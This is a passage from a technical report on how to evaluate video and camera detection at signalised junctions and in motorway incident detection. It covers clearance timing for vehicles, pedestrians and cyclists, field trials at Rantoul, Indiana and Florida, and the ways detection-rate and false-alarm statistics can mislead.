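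A stuck-on call also removes dilemma-zone protection. Whenever someone is waiting elsewhere, the green runs to its maximum and then ends regardless of what is approaching. This complicates the usual advice that a camera should place a constant call when its detection is unreliable. In fog, one of the products at Rantoul placed constant calls even in the zones far from the stop line. On a fast road, that disables the dilemma-zone protection in weather that makes the signal hard to see. An authority that relies on this protection needs a separate plan for fog, such as a lower speed limit.

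### Holding the red for late vehicles and slow walkers

Some systems extend the all-red when a driver seems about to enter late. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic All-Red Extension at Signalized Intersection*, developed a way to predict this from vehicle speeds, using nine cameras at a junction in Palo Alto, California. They set a maximum acceptable rate of false alarms, then chose the threshold that detected the most hazards within that limit. With false alarms at 5 per cent, the method detected from just over 65 to just over 90 per cent of hazards, depending on the approach. They tested it on recorded data, before any trial in which it controlled the signals.

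A detector that misses up to a third of hazards may be good enough here. Suppose that one signal change in 1,000 involves a dangerous late entry, and that the same error rates apply to each change. In 1,000 changes, about a day's worth with a 90-second cycle, the system would extend the all-red period needlessly about 50 times and would probably catch the one real case. If each extension lasts 3 seconds, the needless ones add two and a half minutes of all-red time in total. When the system misses a late driver, the junction behaves as it would have done without it.

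That holds only if nobody has come to depend on the extension. Zhang and colleagues warn that a missed hazard gives "a false sense of security". A Minnesota study cited by the National Academies found that adding a fixed all-red reduced crashes for only about a year, possibly because drivers got used to it. Extra time that appears only occasionally is harder to exploit. *A conceptual framework for dynamic extension of the red clearance interval*, which modelled a similar method using vehicle data, also reports few needless extensions. McCain now sells this function, and its guide, *Red Light Protect*, describes using video, radar or other detection to add red time until the late vehicle clears.

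Under Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), the normal clearance time suits someone who leaves the kerb at the end of the walk signal and walks at 3.5 feet per second. Engineers should consider 2.8 feet per second where older or disabled people often cross. Software that tracks people across the road can also keep traffic at red for a pedestrian who needs longer, but if it misses that person, they get only the normal time. It can also hold traffic by reporting someone who has already left the crossing, so the extension needs an upper limit.

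### Cyclists and motorcyclists

The software may fail to place a call for a cyclist, or the controller may give the cyclist a green that is too short.

Alta Planning + Design's *Bicycle Detection* shows cyclists waiting outside the area an inductive loop covers, where the signal may never respond to them. A camera's detection zone can be larger, but someone has to draw it where cyclists wait. A motorcyclist who stops to one side of the lane can also go undetected. Section 21450.5 of the California Vehicle Code requires new actuated signals to detect lawful bicycle and motorcycle traffic only "to the extent feasible", so it does not require them to detect every rider.

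The timing problem arises because bicycles start slowly. The National Academies reproduce a Californian formula that allows 6 seconds for reacting and accelerating, followed by travel at 14.7 feet per second (10 mph). Under this formula, a cyclist needs 12.5 seconds of green, yellow and all-red combined to cross 90 feet. If a minor street has a minimum green of 5 seconds, a yellow of 3.2 seconds and an all-red of 1.5 seconds, the total is only 9.7 seconds. Unless cars follow and extend the green, the cyclist still has about 40 feet to go when cross traffic gets a green.

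An authority can lengthen the minimum green for everyone, which uses a few extra seconds in every cycle, or lengthen it only when the software recognises a bicycle. If the authority chooses the second option and the software classifies a bicycle as a car, the signal still registers a call, but the green is too short for the cyclist to cross. A test that checks only whether the software detected a road user would count this as a success.

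### Adding time and removing it

Two pedestrian crossings could use the same type of camera to adjust the clearance time in opposite directions. At one, the normal time is adequate, and the controller lengthens it when the software detects someone still crossing. At the other, the normal time allows for a slow walker, and the controller shortens it when the software detects nobody.

If a camera that can only extend the crossing time misses a man with a walking frame, he has the same time he would have had without a camera. If the camera can also end the crossing time early, missing him gives traffic a green light while he is still in the road. A dirty lens or a dark coat against wet tarmac might also lead the software to report an empty crossing. The controller can receive the same output whether the crossing is empty or the software has missed someone.

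A detection that can only add protective time needs far less proof than one that can remove it. Protective time is how long the signal holds conflicting traffic at red while someone finishes crossing or clears the junction. If detection can only add time, the authority has to show that the normal time is adequate and that the extension has a limit. If it can remove time, the authority has to show how rarely the software misses anyone, in every condition in which it may shorten the time. This evidence has to cover wheelchair users and people lying in the road, who rarely appear in training data.

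Caltrans applies this principle unevenly. For vehicles, it lets detection extend the all-red interval but forbids shortening it from cycle to cycle. For pedestrians, it lets detection adjust the clearance time to a person's walking speed or to when the crossing is clear, and it describes devices that can shorten pedestrian intervals as well as extend them. An authority could follow the manual and still build a crossing where one missed detection exposes someone to traffic.

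Calling a system an "extension" does not determine how the rule applies to it. A crossing that extends 15 seconds to 20 and one that cuts 20 seconds to 15 may treat people identically, giving 20 seconds to those the software detects and 15 to those it misses. Safety in both cases depends on whether 15 seconds is enough. Caltrans already allows a similar reduction where slower pedestrians can request extra time with a long button press. Engineers may then assume a walking speed of up to 4 feet per second, which cuts the normal time on a 60-foot crossing from about 17 seconds to 15. If an authority made the same cut because it had installed a camera, anyone the camera missed would have less time to cross than before.

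### Whether detection is a safety matter

One can reasonably argue that signal detection affects only efficiency. The camera influences who gets a green and for how long, while the controller sets the clearance time and the monitor prevents conflicting greens. On this view, a bad camera wastes time, and the authority can buy and test it like any other traffic-counting equipment.

According to the National Academies, an older detector normally fails by placing a continuous call, so the controller gives its lane the maximum green in every cycle, even when the lane is empty. Drivers wait longer, but every approach still gets a green. Cameras can also fail by missing vehicles, as one product did in fog at Rantoul.

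The opposing view is that the efficiency argument fails once the time that protects people depends on detection. A wrong detection can then change that time, so that the controller lets traffic go too early even though it follows every rule correctly. The table shows how well each view fits the uses described above.

| Detector use | Error that matters most | What still protects people | Is it a safety matter? |
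|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a phase | Waiting driver missed | Recall, if the engineer has set it | Yes, without recall |
| Extending green on a slow road | Green ends early or runs long | Full clearance time, maximum green | Rarely |
| Protecting fast vehicles | Vehicle missed, or call stuck on | Full yellow, but at a bad moment | Yes |
| Extending the all-red | Late vehicle missed | Normal all-red | Only if the normal time is too short |
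| Extending pedestrian clearance | Slow walker missed | Normal clearance | Only if the normal time is too short |
| Shortening pedestrian clearance | Person missed | Only the shortest time the settings allow | Yes |
| Serving cyclists | No call, or too little time | Recall and a long enough minimum green | Yes, without both |

A wrong detection affects only efficiency when the detector extends an ordinary green, or adds time where the normal time is adequate. In other uses it can affect safety, at least without recall or a suitable minimum green. Whether detection is a safety matter therefore depends on its use and the signal's settings, so an authority cannot decide this once for a camera model. If the same camera extends a green, calls a side road and protects fast traffic, the authority needs evidence for all three uses, and further evidence if someone later enables a function that shortens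 a crossing time.

### Adaptive and learned control

Adaptive software can send new timings or intervene in individual greens, but it has no direct control over the lamps. A well-designed interface accepts only a few types of request, and the controller still applies its own minimum greens, clearance times and phase order.

The architecture that Zhang and colleagues document is a narrow example. Cameras measure vehicle speeds at set points on the approach, and software joins the measurements into tracks. A statistical model, fitted beforehand to data from the junction, estimates whether a late vehicle is likely to conflict with cross traffic. If the risk passes a threshold, the software requests a longer all-red through the controller's interface. The model can be wrong in many ways, but they all lead to either an unnecessary extension or no extension. An engineer can assess both outcomes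 without understanding every calculation in the model.

Software that chooses phases and green times has more freedom, and can do harm while obeying every limit. If it minimises the average delay of the vehicles it detects, it may repeatedly postpone the green for a side road with two cars in favour of a main road with 40. Pedestrians and cyclists missing from its measurements are left out of that average. A limit on the longest wait helps only people whose request for a green signal has been registered.

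Frequent switching creates a different risk, because each yellow on a fast road can catch a driver in the dilemma zone, even if it is legal and correctly timed. Halving the cycle from 120 seconds to 60 doubles the yellows on each approach from 30 an hour to 60. Long greens can also cause trouble away from the junction, for instance if the queue they create on another approach reaches back to a motorway or a railway crossing.

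The limits also need protection. The Californian rule against varying the length of the yellow applies within a single timing plan, and Caltrans allows different plans to have different clearance times. A system that writes a new plan every few minutes could therefore change those times without breaking the rule as worded. Caltrans also requires the responsible public agency to approve any change in timing. For adaptive control, the agency can approve the permitted range of timings in advance and store the minimum greens and clearance times where the adaptive software cannot alter them.

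## Testing detection at signalised junctions

To find out how often a camera system makes each of the four call errors, an authority has to compare its calls with ground truth, an independent record of what happened. At a busy junction this means checking thousands of vehicles, and the errors that matter most are rare. Watching all the video would take too long, so testers compare the camera system with a second detector, and people check only the moments when the two disagree.

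### Reference loops and recorded video

*Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 1* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2008) describes a test at Rantoul, Illinois. Three commercial systems, Autoscope, Iteris and Peek, each had a camera about 40 feet (12 metres) up on the same lighting arm. The cameras faced an approach with two left-turn lanes and a third lane for traffic going straight on or turning right. Each lane had one inductive loop at the stop line and another 250 feet back, and the vendors drew detection zones at the same places. A recorder checked all 24 outputs, six from the loops and six from each video system, every 50 milliseconds.

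A computer program then compared the records. For each loop call, it searched for a video call in the same lane, allowing a margin of a few seconds because the loops and video zones did not cover exactly the same piece of road. If it found none, it flagged a possible missed call. It also flagged a possible false call when a video call had no matching loop call. People watched the video of every flagged moment and decided whether the error was real. The researchers had set the margins by comparing the program's results with those of people watching the video, and had checked the margins on other recordings.

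If people check the video only when the loop and the camera disagree, they won't notice a motorcycle that both missed. This risk was small at Rantoul because three video systems covered the same lanes and the researchers found no loop errors. A test of one camera against one loop lacks that protection, so people should also watch video from some randomly chosen periods when the two agreed.

The reference must also keep working when the camera fails. Loops do, but the video at Rantoul came from the cameras under test, and in dense fog it may not have shown whether a vehicle was there. Loops also do not detect pedestrians and can miss bicycles. A heat-sensing camera is one alternative. *Evaluation of Thermal Image Video Sensors for Stop Bar Detection at Signalized Intersections* describes a 24-hour test of two such products beside an ordinary video system, again using loops to flag disagreements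 and people to settle them. There were no missed calls longer than 10 seconds. If an authority has no second sensor that responds to pedestrians, someone has to watch all the footage, at least for sample periods.

### Light and weather at Rantoul

Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi (2009) studied lighting in *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 2*. Their baseline was ten hours of recordings from cloudy, windless noons on five days, because those conditions suit cameras best. For every other condition they also combined recordings from several days, choosing periods when the light and weather stayed the same. Dusk is so short that they needed 20 days to collect 200 minutes of it. *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 3* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2009) covers wind, and a fourth volume by Medina and colleagues covers rain, snow and fog.

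The table combines their results for the stop line. False calls are shown as a percentage of all calls the system placed in its three stop-line zones. The last column covers only Peek in the straight-on lane, and shows missed vehicles as a percentage of the calls from the loop there.

| Condition | False calls, Autoscope | False calls, Iteris | False calls, Peek | Missed vehicles, Peek, straight-on lane |
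|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 3.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| Cloudy noon, wind | 3.9 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Sunny morning | 11.2 | 20.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 |
| Sunny morning, wind | 25.3 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 2.4 |
| Dawn | 21.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 18.8 |
| Dusk | 33.7 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 29.1 |
| Night | 29.5 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 19.1 |
| Night, wind | 34.6 | 59.2 | 11.5 | 26.6 |
| Rain by day | 11.7 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Rain at night | 39.9 | 47.1 | 24.0 | 15.9 |
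| Snow by day | 88.4 | 64.2 | 91.1 | 5.9 |
| Snow at night | 65.0 | 67.6 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| Light fog by day | 9.2 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Dense fog by day | 8.4 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 13.8 |

*Changes in Video Detection Performance at Signalized Intersections under Different Illumination Conditions* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2009), the journal article on the lighting study, reports higher rates of false calls at the stop line, of up to 31 per cent at dawn, 51 per cent at dusk and 35 per cent at night. These figures are for the worst combination of system and zone, and are percentages of the calls that system placed in that zone. The full report's highest figure for dawn is slightly lower, at just under 30 per cent.

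Many of the errors came from details of the site. On sunny mornings, the shadow of a signal pole moved across all three lanes and held calls on after vehicles had left, which affected 6.9 per cent of Autoscope's stop-line calls. On windy nights, the swaying image repeatedly moved the edge of one Iteris zone over a raised median, which could trigger a false call each time. On wet nights, signals facing the other way triggered false calls when they changed colour and reflected off the road. In snow, slight camera movement made dark tyre tracks register as vehicles.

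At the stop line, Autoscope and Iteris missed only one vehicle between them across all these conditions, while Peek missed hundreds, nearly all in one lane. In the zones 250 feet back, all three missed more vehicles when visibility was poor. In dense fog, Iteris missed 14 per cent of the vehicles there, Autoscope 18 per cent and Peek 40 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent each at cloudy noon. In daytime snow, Iteris missed 12 per cent, Autoscope 7 per cent and Peek 23 per cent. Engineers rely on such zones on fast roads to avoid badly timed yellow lights.

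### Denominators and averages

The percentage of calls that are false can understate the difference between two detection systems. In daytime snow, 91 per cent of Peek's stop-line calls were false, compared with 64 per cent of Iteris's. But Peek placed 7,998 calls and Iteris 2,030, while only 553 vehicles passed. Peek therefore placed about 810 false calls an hour, more than five times Iteris's rate of about 145.

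The dense-fog row is misleading in the other direction. Iteris's false-call rate looks almost as good as at noon, although Iteris was the product that placed constant calls for most of that time. A constant call can last half an hour but adds at most one to the count of false calls. The number of false calls per hour and the share of time the system reports an empty lane as occupied would each give an engineer a better idea of how the signals would behave.

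Pooling results can hide a dangerous error from a buyer who sees only the overall figure. Combining the cloudy-noon and dusk results for all three systems gives a detection rate of 99.5 per cent for vehicles at the stop line. That figure includes Peek's straight-on lane at dusk, where the system missed 39 of 134 vehicles.

A high error rate can also be harmless. The leftmost lane had some of the highest false-call rates because vehicles turning left from the lane beside it crossed its detection zone in the camera image. Medina and colleagues point out that an extra call caused by a vehicle in the second lane may make practically no difference, because both lanes turn left on the same green. At a junction where the neighbouring lane had a different phase, the same error could stop main-road traffic to give an empty lane a green.

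### Sorting errors by what the signal does next

The Rantoul figures for missed vehicles do not separate drivers waiting at red from drivers passing through on green. A driver who is missed while waiting at red may never get a green, while one missed on green is usually unaffected. *Impact of Camera and Lighting Position on Video Detection Precision* (Rhodes, Jennings and Bullock, 2006) describes an earlier proposal by MacCarley and Palen to sort errors by whether the signal was red or green at the time.

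*Vendor Comparison of Video Detection Systems* (Rhodes, Smaglik and Bullock, 2006) reports the Indiana researchers' tests of the same three makes at a junction in Noblesville. It sorts the errors by their effect on the signals and separately counts those longer than 5 seconds, which excludes brief flickers. In 24-hour tests on two days, the counts ranged from 9 to 147 for missed detections and from 16 to 149 for false calls. The loops missed one vehicle, which took an erratic path, and made one false call, which ran on for eight seconds for no known reason.

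The researchers found that none of the three video detection systems was clearly the best. They judged that all three needed recalibrating only four months after the manufacturers' representatives had installed them, so a single acceptance test would have overstated their later performance. Indiana had suspended new video detection at signals after a critical study in 2001, and the researchers concluded that their results justified keeping the suspension.

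A count of detected vehicles does not capture timing errors. At night, for example, headlights place calls early, and Rhodes and colleagues explain why this matters when a green depends on the gaps between vehicles. Vehicles 2 seconds apart correspond to a flow of 1,800 an hour, and vehicles 3 seconds apart to only 1,200. If headlights place each call one second early and the passage time is 1.6 seconds, a true gap of 2.5 seconds is measured as 1.5 seconds, and the green continues when it should have ended.

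Camera position can reduce this effect. In *Evaluation of Stop Bar Video Detection Accuracy at Signalized Intersections* (Rhodes, Bullock and colleagues, 2006), a camera directly above the stop line in West Lafayette performed very consistently by day and night. That position would not correct the timing errors that Grossman and colleagues traced to glare in their 2024 Minnesota comparison. A test that allows a margin of several seconds, as the one at Rantoul did, can count early or late detections as correct.

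Most published tables count a missed car at the back of a queue the same as a missed car alone on a side road at midnight, although only the second is likely to lead to the driver running a red light. For a safety case, it is therefore worth recording the signal state at each missed detection, how long the road user had been waiting, and whether another road user's demand triggered the green anyway.

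### Tuning before the test

At Rantoul, the vendors set up their own systems. The researchers then gave them early results and, later, an hour of video, and the vendors had two chances to change their settings before the main tests began. This is a fair way to compare products at their best, but it gives vendors more help than they get at an ordinary junction, which has no reference loops and nobody checking errors on video.

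Peek's changes show that tuning can reduce one type of error while increasing others. In the first set-up, the system often lost cars waiting at night because their headlights pointed past the end of the zone. The vendor extended the zones beyond the stop line, zoomed in the camera and installed newer software. Dropped calls at night fell from 11.4 per cent of loop calls to none. However, false calls rose from 2.0 to 8.5 per cent of Peek's calls, and missed vehicles rose from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent of loop calls.

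All of those missed vehicles were in the straight-on lane, where the rate went from 0.8 to 19.1 per cent. The worst column in the Rantoul table therefore results from a change meant to improve the system. The researchers watched the videos but could find no clear reason for most of the misses. The vendor had changed the software, the zoom and the zones together, so the results cannot show which was responsible.

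An authority that checked only whether the dropped calls had stopped would have approved this change. After any retuning, the tester needs to repeat the whole test in every lane, on days the vendor did not use for tuning. The test should use the same software version, zone drawings and thresholds that will go into service. An authority that plans to install the product at 50 junctions should test at least a few sites that its usual contractor has set up without special help, because those will resemble the other sites more closely than a showcase site does.

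Another reason to keep test video from the vendor is that a neural network trained on it may do well on that video without improving at other junctions.

### What is known about newer detectors

The products tested in Rantoul and Indiana date from about 20 years ago, before the neural-network products now on sale. Testers in Idaho later compared eight alternatives to loops at one stop line (four video systems, one radar, one infrared and two hybrids) under six conditions that included night, wind and rain. Side-by-side tests have continued, but it is hard to find independent tests of current neural-network products that report results separately for each condition and type of road user.

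A good current product is unlikely to place 800 false calls an hour in snow, but a safety case cannot use that expectation as a measured rate. In recent research, developers often test their own software on short recordings, such as the six clips used in the Indian trial. These tests can show that a method is promising, but not how often an installed product fails to detect someone over a winter.

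Evidence is scarcest for pedestrians and cyclists, especially at night and in rain. The Rantoul tests covered vehicles and recorded pedestrians mainly as a cause of false calls. Even motorcycles appear in the results only by chance. On windy noons, three of the five vehicles that Peek missed at the stop line were motorcycles, and on a calm night it dropped the call for a motorcycle that then waited another 19 seconds. These cases are worrying, but the results do not include the total number of motorcycles, so nobody can calculate their detection rate.

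An authority that buys a neural-network detector today will therefore probably have to produce much of the evidence itself or require it in the contract.

### A matrix of conditions and road users

The simplest way to avoid a misleading average is to set out the results in a table, with conditions down the side and road users across the top. The conditions should come from the known causes of failure, and the road users should include everyone who may legally use the junction, even those who seldom do. The following results are invented, for a first round of testing at one junction. Each entry gives the number of road users missed out of the number observed.

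| Condition | Cars | Motorcycles | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 1 of 4,000 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 150 | 6 of 900 | 0 of 3 |
| Low sun | 3 of 600 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 110 | None seen |
| Dry night | 2 of 900 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 15 | 9 of 90 | None seen |
| Wet night | 4 of 300 | None seen | None seen | 5 of 20 | None seen |

The pedestrian figure for wet nights is bad enough to stop the project, or at least that use of the camera, even though it involves only five people. The entry "0 of 3" missed for wheelchair users is almost no evidence of reliability, since a detector that missed half of them would still detect three in a row one time in eight. A cell needs more observations when the acceptable error rate is lower.

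The matrix also needs a separate sheet for each lane or waiting area, because a fault may affect only one, as Peek's did. This multiplies the number of cells, and many will stay empty however long the camera runs. At Rantoul, 315 minutes of dawn recordings from ten days contained only 257 vehicles. Autoscope's false-call rate in the leftmost lane rose from 9.5 to 16 per cent at dawn, but with so few calls the researchers could not rule out chance.

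Testers can fill some empty cells by staging the event. A volunteer can ride a bicycle up to the stop line 50 times on a wet night, or wait at the crossing in a wheelchair, wearing dark clothes, while the old detectors or a fixed-time plan runs the signals. Volunteers will be more alert and perhaps more visible than the public, so testers should vary the volunteers' clothing, position and speed. Staging also gives exact ground truth, because the testers know when each volunteer arrived and left.

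If nobody can stage the event, the authority can exclude that condition from the operating conditions and set the signals to run without relying on detection when it occurs. For example, it could set recall on the side road and the crossing from dusk to dawn until it has results for wet nights. The camera can keep collecting evidence in the meantime. Recall will waste some green time at night, when traffic is light.

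A tester who fills an empty cell with the result from a neighbouring one needs to justify doing so. Good detection of cars on wet nights is little evidence that the system will detect cyclists, who have smaller lights and a much smaller outline. Results for cyclists on dry nights give some evidence about wet nights, but the dry test leaves out reflections, which are a known cause of failure. A tester should never fill an empty cell with the overall average, because most of that average comes from cars in daylight.

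### Altered images and simulation

Fog may occur at a site on only a few days a year, so testers sometimes simulate it with an image-corruption test. They take recorded frames for which they already know the correct answer and add artificial fog, rain, blur, darkness or noise in increasing amounts. The vehicles and people stay in the same positions, so the original labels are still correct. The tester can then find the level of fog at which the software begins to miss pedestrians, and repeat the test on the same frames after every software update.

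Real weather also changes what people and equipment do. Adding artificial fog to a clear daytime recording leaves the headlights off, although headlights affected the light-fog results at Rantoul. It also leaves out the camera's response, such as a longer exposure, and the signals' reflections on a wet road. A corruption test may therefore get the size of the effect wrong, and sometimes its direction. If the authority has even an hour of real fog footage from the site, it should check whether the artificial fog produces similar errors before relying on it.

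Simulation generates the whole scene by computer. A tester can simulate a wheelchair user on the crossing at night a thousand times, each time with a different coat, speed and passing lorry, and always know what the software should detect. This is a cheap way to find weaknesses, and if the software fails in simulation, there is good reason to stage the same event on the road. A success is weaker evidence, because a computer-generated person may be easier to detect than a real one.

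Another kind of simulation uses no images. The tester connects the real controller, with its real settings, to simulated traffic and removes or adds calls at the rates measured on site. This shows how long a side-road driver waits if the camera misses one car in 20, or whether a stuck-on call delays the crossing beyond an acceptable limit. The results depend on the controller's rules, which the test reproduces exactly, so they are more trustworthy than results that depend on how realistic an image looks. They are only as accurate as the error rates used, which still have to be measured on site.

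A simulation cannot show how often a condition occurs at a particular junction, and testers can only simulate causes they have thought of. At Rantoul, exhaust fumes from one vehicle triggered two false calls in the next lane. On sunny, windy mornings, the short shadow of a kerb contributed to one Iteris zone placing 3,893 calls in ten hours, 88 per cent of them false. A tester could easily add either cause to a simulation now that both have been found on the road.

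## Testing incident detection on motorways and in tunnels

A tester at a junction can observe hundreds of vehicles an hour, but the events a motorway system is meant to detect are rare. *Stopped vehicle detection and reporting* (Huisken, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2021), a survey of European practice, gives an average of about 41,000 live-lane breakdowns a year on 3,100 km of English motorway. At that rate, a camera covering 200 metres of road would record fewer than three a year.

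A shortage of recorded incidents can stop a test before it starts. Rindt (2018), in *Situational Awareness for Transportation Management*, describes a plan to compare commercial systems on video from a Californian control room. Finding enough broken-down vehicles and debris would have required many hours of footage. The only available link supplied intermittent, poor-quality video from four cameras, with no good examples of incidents, so the researchers reviewed the literature instead. A Michigan pilot with several vendors went ahead, but MDOT, the state's transport department, reports that the limits of the installation made the safety benefits hard to verify.

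### One system, six results

Suppose that software analyses video from ten cameras for 30 days. In that time 50 vehicles stop inside the detection zones, 40 on the hard shoulder and 10 in live lanes. The software detects 36 on the shoulder and 4 in live lanes, and sends 60 alerts that match no stopped vehicle. The control room's own log, compiled from phone calls and patrols, lists 20 of the 50 vehicles, and the software detects 18 of those.

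| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Events detected ÷ all real events | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Detection rate in live lanes | Live-lane events detected ÷ all live-lane events | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Share of logged incidents detected | Logged incidents detected ÷ all logged incidents | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| False discovery rate | False alerts ÷ all alerts | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| False alerts per camera per day | False alerts ÷ (cameras × days) | 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 |
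| Minutes of video without a false alert | 1 − (false alerts ÷ minutes of video) | 1 − (60 ÷ 432,000) = 99.99% |

All six results are correct. A supplier could use them to advertise 90 per cent detection and video that is 99.99 per cent free of false alerts, while an operator could object that most of the alerts are false and that the software misses most vehicles stopped in live lanes.

The false discovery rate also depends on how often vehicles stop. On a quieter road, where only five vehicles stop in the month, the same software might detect four and send 60 false alerts, which raises the rate from 60 to 94 per cent. Huisken and colleagues prefer this rate to a count per day because they regard it as independent of traffic and of the number of stopped vehicles. That is true only if false alerts rise and fall with real ones, and there is no reason to expect this of false alerts caused by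 glare or shadows. The count per camera per day is easier to scale up. At 0.2 false alerts per camera per day, a control room with 500 cameras would get 100 a day.

The same problem affects research contests that use short clips. MIVIA's *AID CONTEST 2026* ranks entries by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of detections that are correct. Suppose an entry detects 90 per cent of incidents and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of clips without incidents. Its precision is 90 per cent if half the clips contain incidents, but below 1 per cent if one clip in 1,000 does, which is still a high rate for a motorway.

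Time to detect is the interval between the vehicle stopping and the alert. Huisken and colleagues divide it into the time the system takes to recognise a possible event, to check it and to send the alert. An average covers only the events that the system detected, since a missed vehicle has no detection time. If the software in the example took 20 seconds for 30 vehicles and 200 seconds for the other 10 it detected, the median is 20 seconds and the mean 65. The share of all stopped vehicles for which the control room received an alert within 30 seconds, here 30 of 50 or 60 per cent, is more useful because late and missed detections both lower it. Delay matters because the likelihood of a secondary crash rises by about 2.8 per cent for each minute that the original incident remains a hazard, according to an estimate cited by Rindt.

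### Three systems on six cameras in Florida

In early 2025, researchers tested three commercial systems on live video from six existing roadside cameras in Broward County, Florida, and published the results in August 2026. Operators could still turn and zoom the cameras, which returned to a preset view after 15 minutes without use. Each vendor drew its own detection zones and chose how long a vehicle had to stand still before the software sent an alert. Only one product let the user change that time.

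The researchers checked each alert against a clip or still image and counted it as false if they could not confirm an incident. They used only alerts sent while the camera was at its preset view. The table gives the results for stopped vehicles. These cover 46 days for Systems 1 and 2 and 43 days for System 3, which was out of use for part of the trial.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
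| Alerts | 163 | 341 | 84 |
| Confirmed | 107 | 157 | 27 |
| False | 56 | 184 | 57 |
| False discovery rate, off-peak | 29% | 56% | 41% |
| False discovery rate, peak | 44% | 59% | 81% |
| False alerts per camera per day | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Systems 1 and 3 produced false alerts about equally often, but System 1 found four times as many real events as System 3. System 2 found the most real events but also produced more than three times as many false alerts as either of the others. Nobody watched all the video, so the number of stopped vehicles each system missed is unknown.

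Operators would probably have seen worse results than the trial reported, because the researchers excluded alerts sent while the camera was away from its preset view. These made up 637 of System 2's 978 stopped-vehicle alerts. Many were false, or came after an operator had zoomed in on an incident that the control room already knew about. Operators receive such alerts unless the software recognises that the camera has moved and stops sending them. Some of the products reportedly could do this, but the trial did not test it.

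The three systems raised false alerts for different reasons. Stop-and-go traffic caused 48 of System 1's 56 false alerts. Most of System 2's came from other things in the picture, such as shadows, signs, construction barrels and reflected light. One camera produced 55 of System 2's 133 false off-peak alerts, many of them from glare and reflections at night. Without that camera, the system's off-peak false discovery rate would have been 44 per cent instead of 56. Slow traffic caused 41 of System 3's 46 false alerts at peak times. A longer stop timer might help with Systems 1 and 3, but it would do little about traffic signs that the software misclassifies as cars.

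In rain, 42 of System 2's 45 alerts were false. System 1 sent one alert, also false, and System 3 sent none. System 3 may have missed every vehicle that stopped, so its lack of false alerts does not show that it coped best with rain. It may also have missed stopped vehicles at night, when its false discovery rate fell but it sent only 11 alerts, compared with 73 by day.

System 3 did worst on stopped vehicles, but all 29 of its pedestrian alerts were correct, whereas 7 of System 1's 18 and 8 of System 2's 32 were false. An authority that wanted to detect people on the carriageway might therefore choose System 3, although 29 alerts are too few to be sure it is better, and none of them came in rain.

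### Which alerts were false

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, leaving out System 2's alerts from the troublesome camera. This statistical model estimates how each factor changes the odds of an alert being false (the number of false alerts divided by the number of true ones) when the other factors stay the same. Compared with System 1, the odds were 4 times as high for System 2 and 7.5 times as high for System 3. Peak hours multiplied the odds by 2.4, while night made no clear difference. The odds at the worst camera site were more than 40 times those at the best.

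Rain and a position in a travel lane had by far the largest effects, with rain multiplying the odds by 97 and a position in a travel lane by 105. The rain figure is very imprecise because it is based on 36 alerts, only one of which was true. The data are compatible with any value from about 12 to almost 800.

For System 1 at the reference camera, on a dry day outside peak hours, the model estimates a 78 per cent chance that an alert from a travel lane is false, compared with 3 per cent for an alert from the shoulder. Stop-and-go traffic in the travel lanes is the likely reason. Operators would therefore have the least reason to trust the alerts that need the fastest response. An overall false discovery rate would not show this problem, because it is calculated mostly from shoulder alerts.

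Raising a detection threshold usually reduces false alerts but increases missed events, while better video quality can reduce both. *Performance evaluation of video analytics* (2017) describes a pilot that connected a commercial product to existing highway cameras. As the video setting went from low to high quality, the detection rate rose from 25 to 80 per cent and false alerts fell from 28 to 12.5 per cent. An authority that plans to reuse existing cameras should therefore test the software on the compressed video that the software will receive.

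### Why an incident log does not give a detection rate

The Florida researchers compared the confirmed stopped-vehicle alerts with the state's incident database, which combined the control room's records with reports from the navigation app Waze. They counted an alert as matched if the database had an incident within half a mile and 30 minutes of it. Between 23 and 27 per cent of the alerts matched a record, except for System 2 outside peak hours, where 12 per cent did. Most of the unmatched alerts were for vehicles on the shoulder or in work zones, and some of these incidents were probably too minor for anyone to log.

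This matching rate is the share of confirmed alerts that appear in the log, so it does not measure how many incidents the systems missed. The share of logged incidents that the software detected looks more like a detection rate, but the log lists only incidents that somebody noticed. A stopped car that neither the software nor anyone else reports therefore does not count as a miss. The incidents people notice, such as a crash that blocks two lanes at noon, are probably also the easiest for software to detect.

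Comparing alerts with logged incidents by location can understate or overstate the software's performance. The detection zones in Florida covered 200 to 700 feet of road, while cameras in urban areas stand about a mile apart, so the software could monitor only 4 to 13 per cent of the route. An incident logged half a mile from the camera was outside its view, so counting it as missed would be unfair. But a rule that matches an alert to any incident within half a mile can pair it with a different breakdown nearby.

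An incident log used to test a detection system may include that system's own reports. Cornwell (2023), in *SHADAR Project Final Report*, compared Waze alerts with about 120,000 stopped-vehicle records in the Dutch national traffic database and found a matching alert for 93 per cent of the records. Cornwell takes this to imply a high detection rate, but the database already draws on Waze, so the comparison partly checks Waze against itself. Only 31 per cent of Waze alerts matched a database record, and the rest could be false alerts, short stops or real hazards missing from the database.

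The Florida figures for detection delay have the same weakness. The systems' median detection times ranged from 55 seconds earlier than Waze to 71 seconds later. Compared with the control room's records, the medians were 113 to 739 seconds earlier. Those comparisons used only 3 to 13 incidents per system, and only System 2 was earlier by a statistically significant margin. For System 1, individual differences ranged from almost 28 minutes earlier to more than 22 minutes later. An operator may also take a while to log a car on the shoulder, so these figures do not measure the time from a vehicle stopping to the alert.

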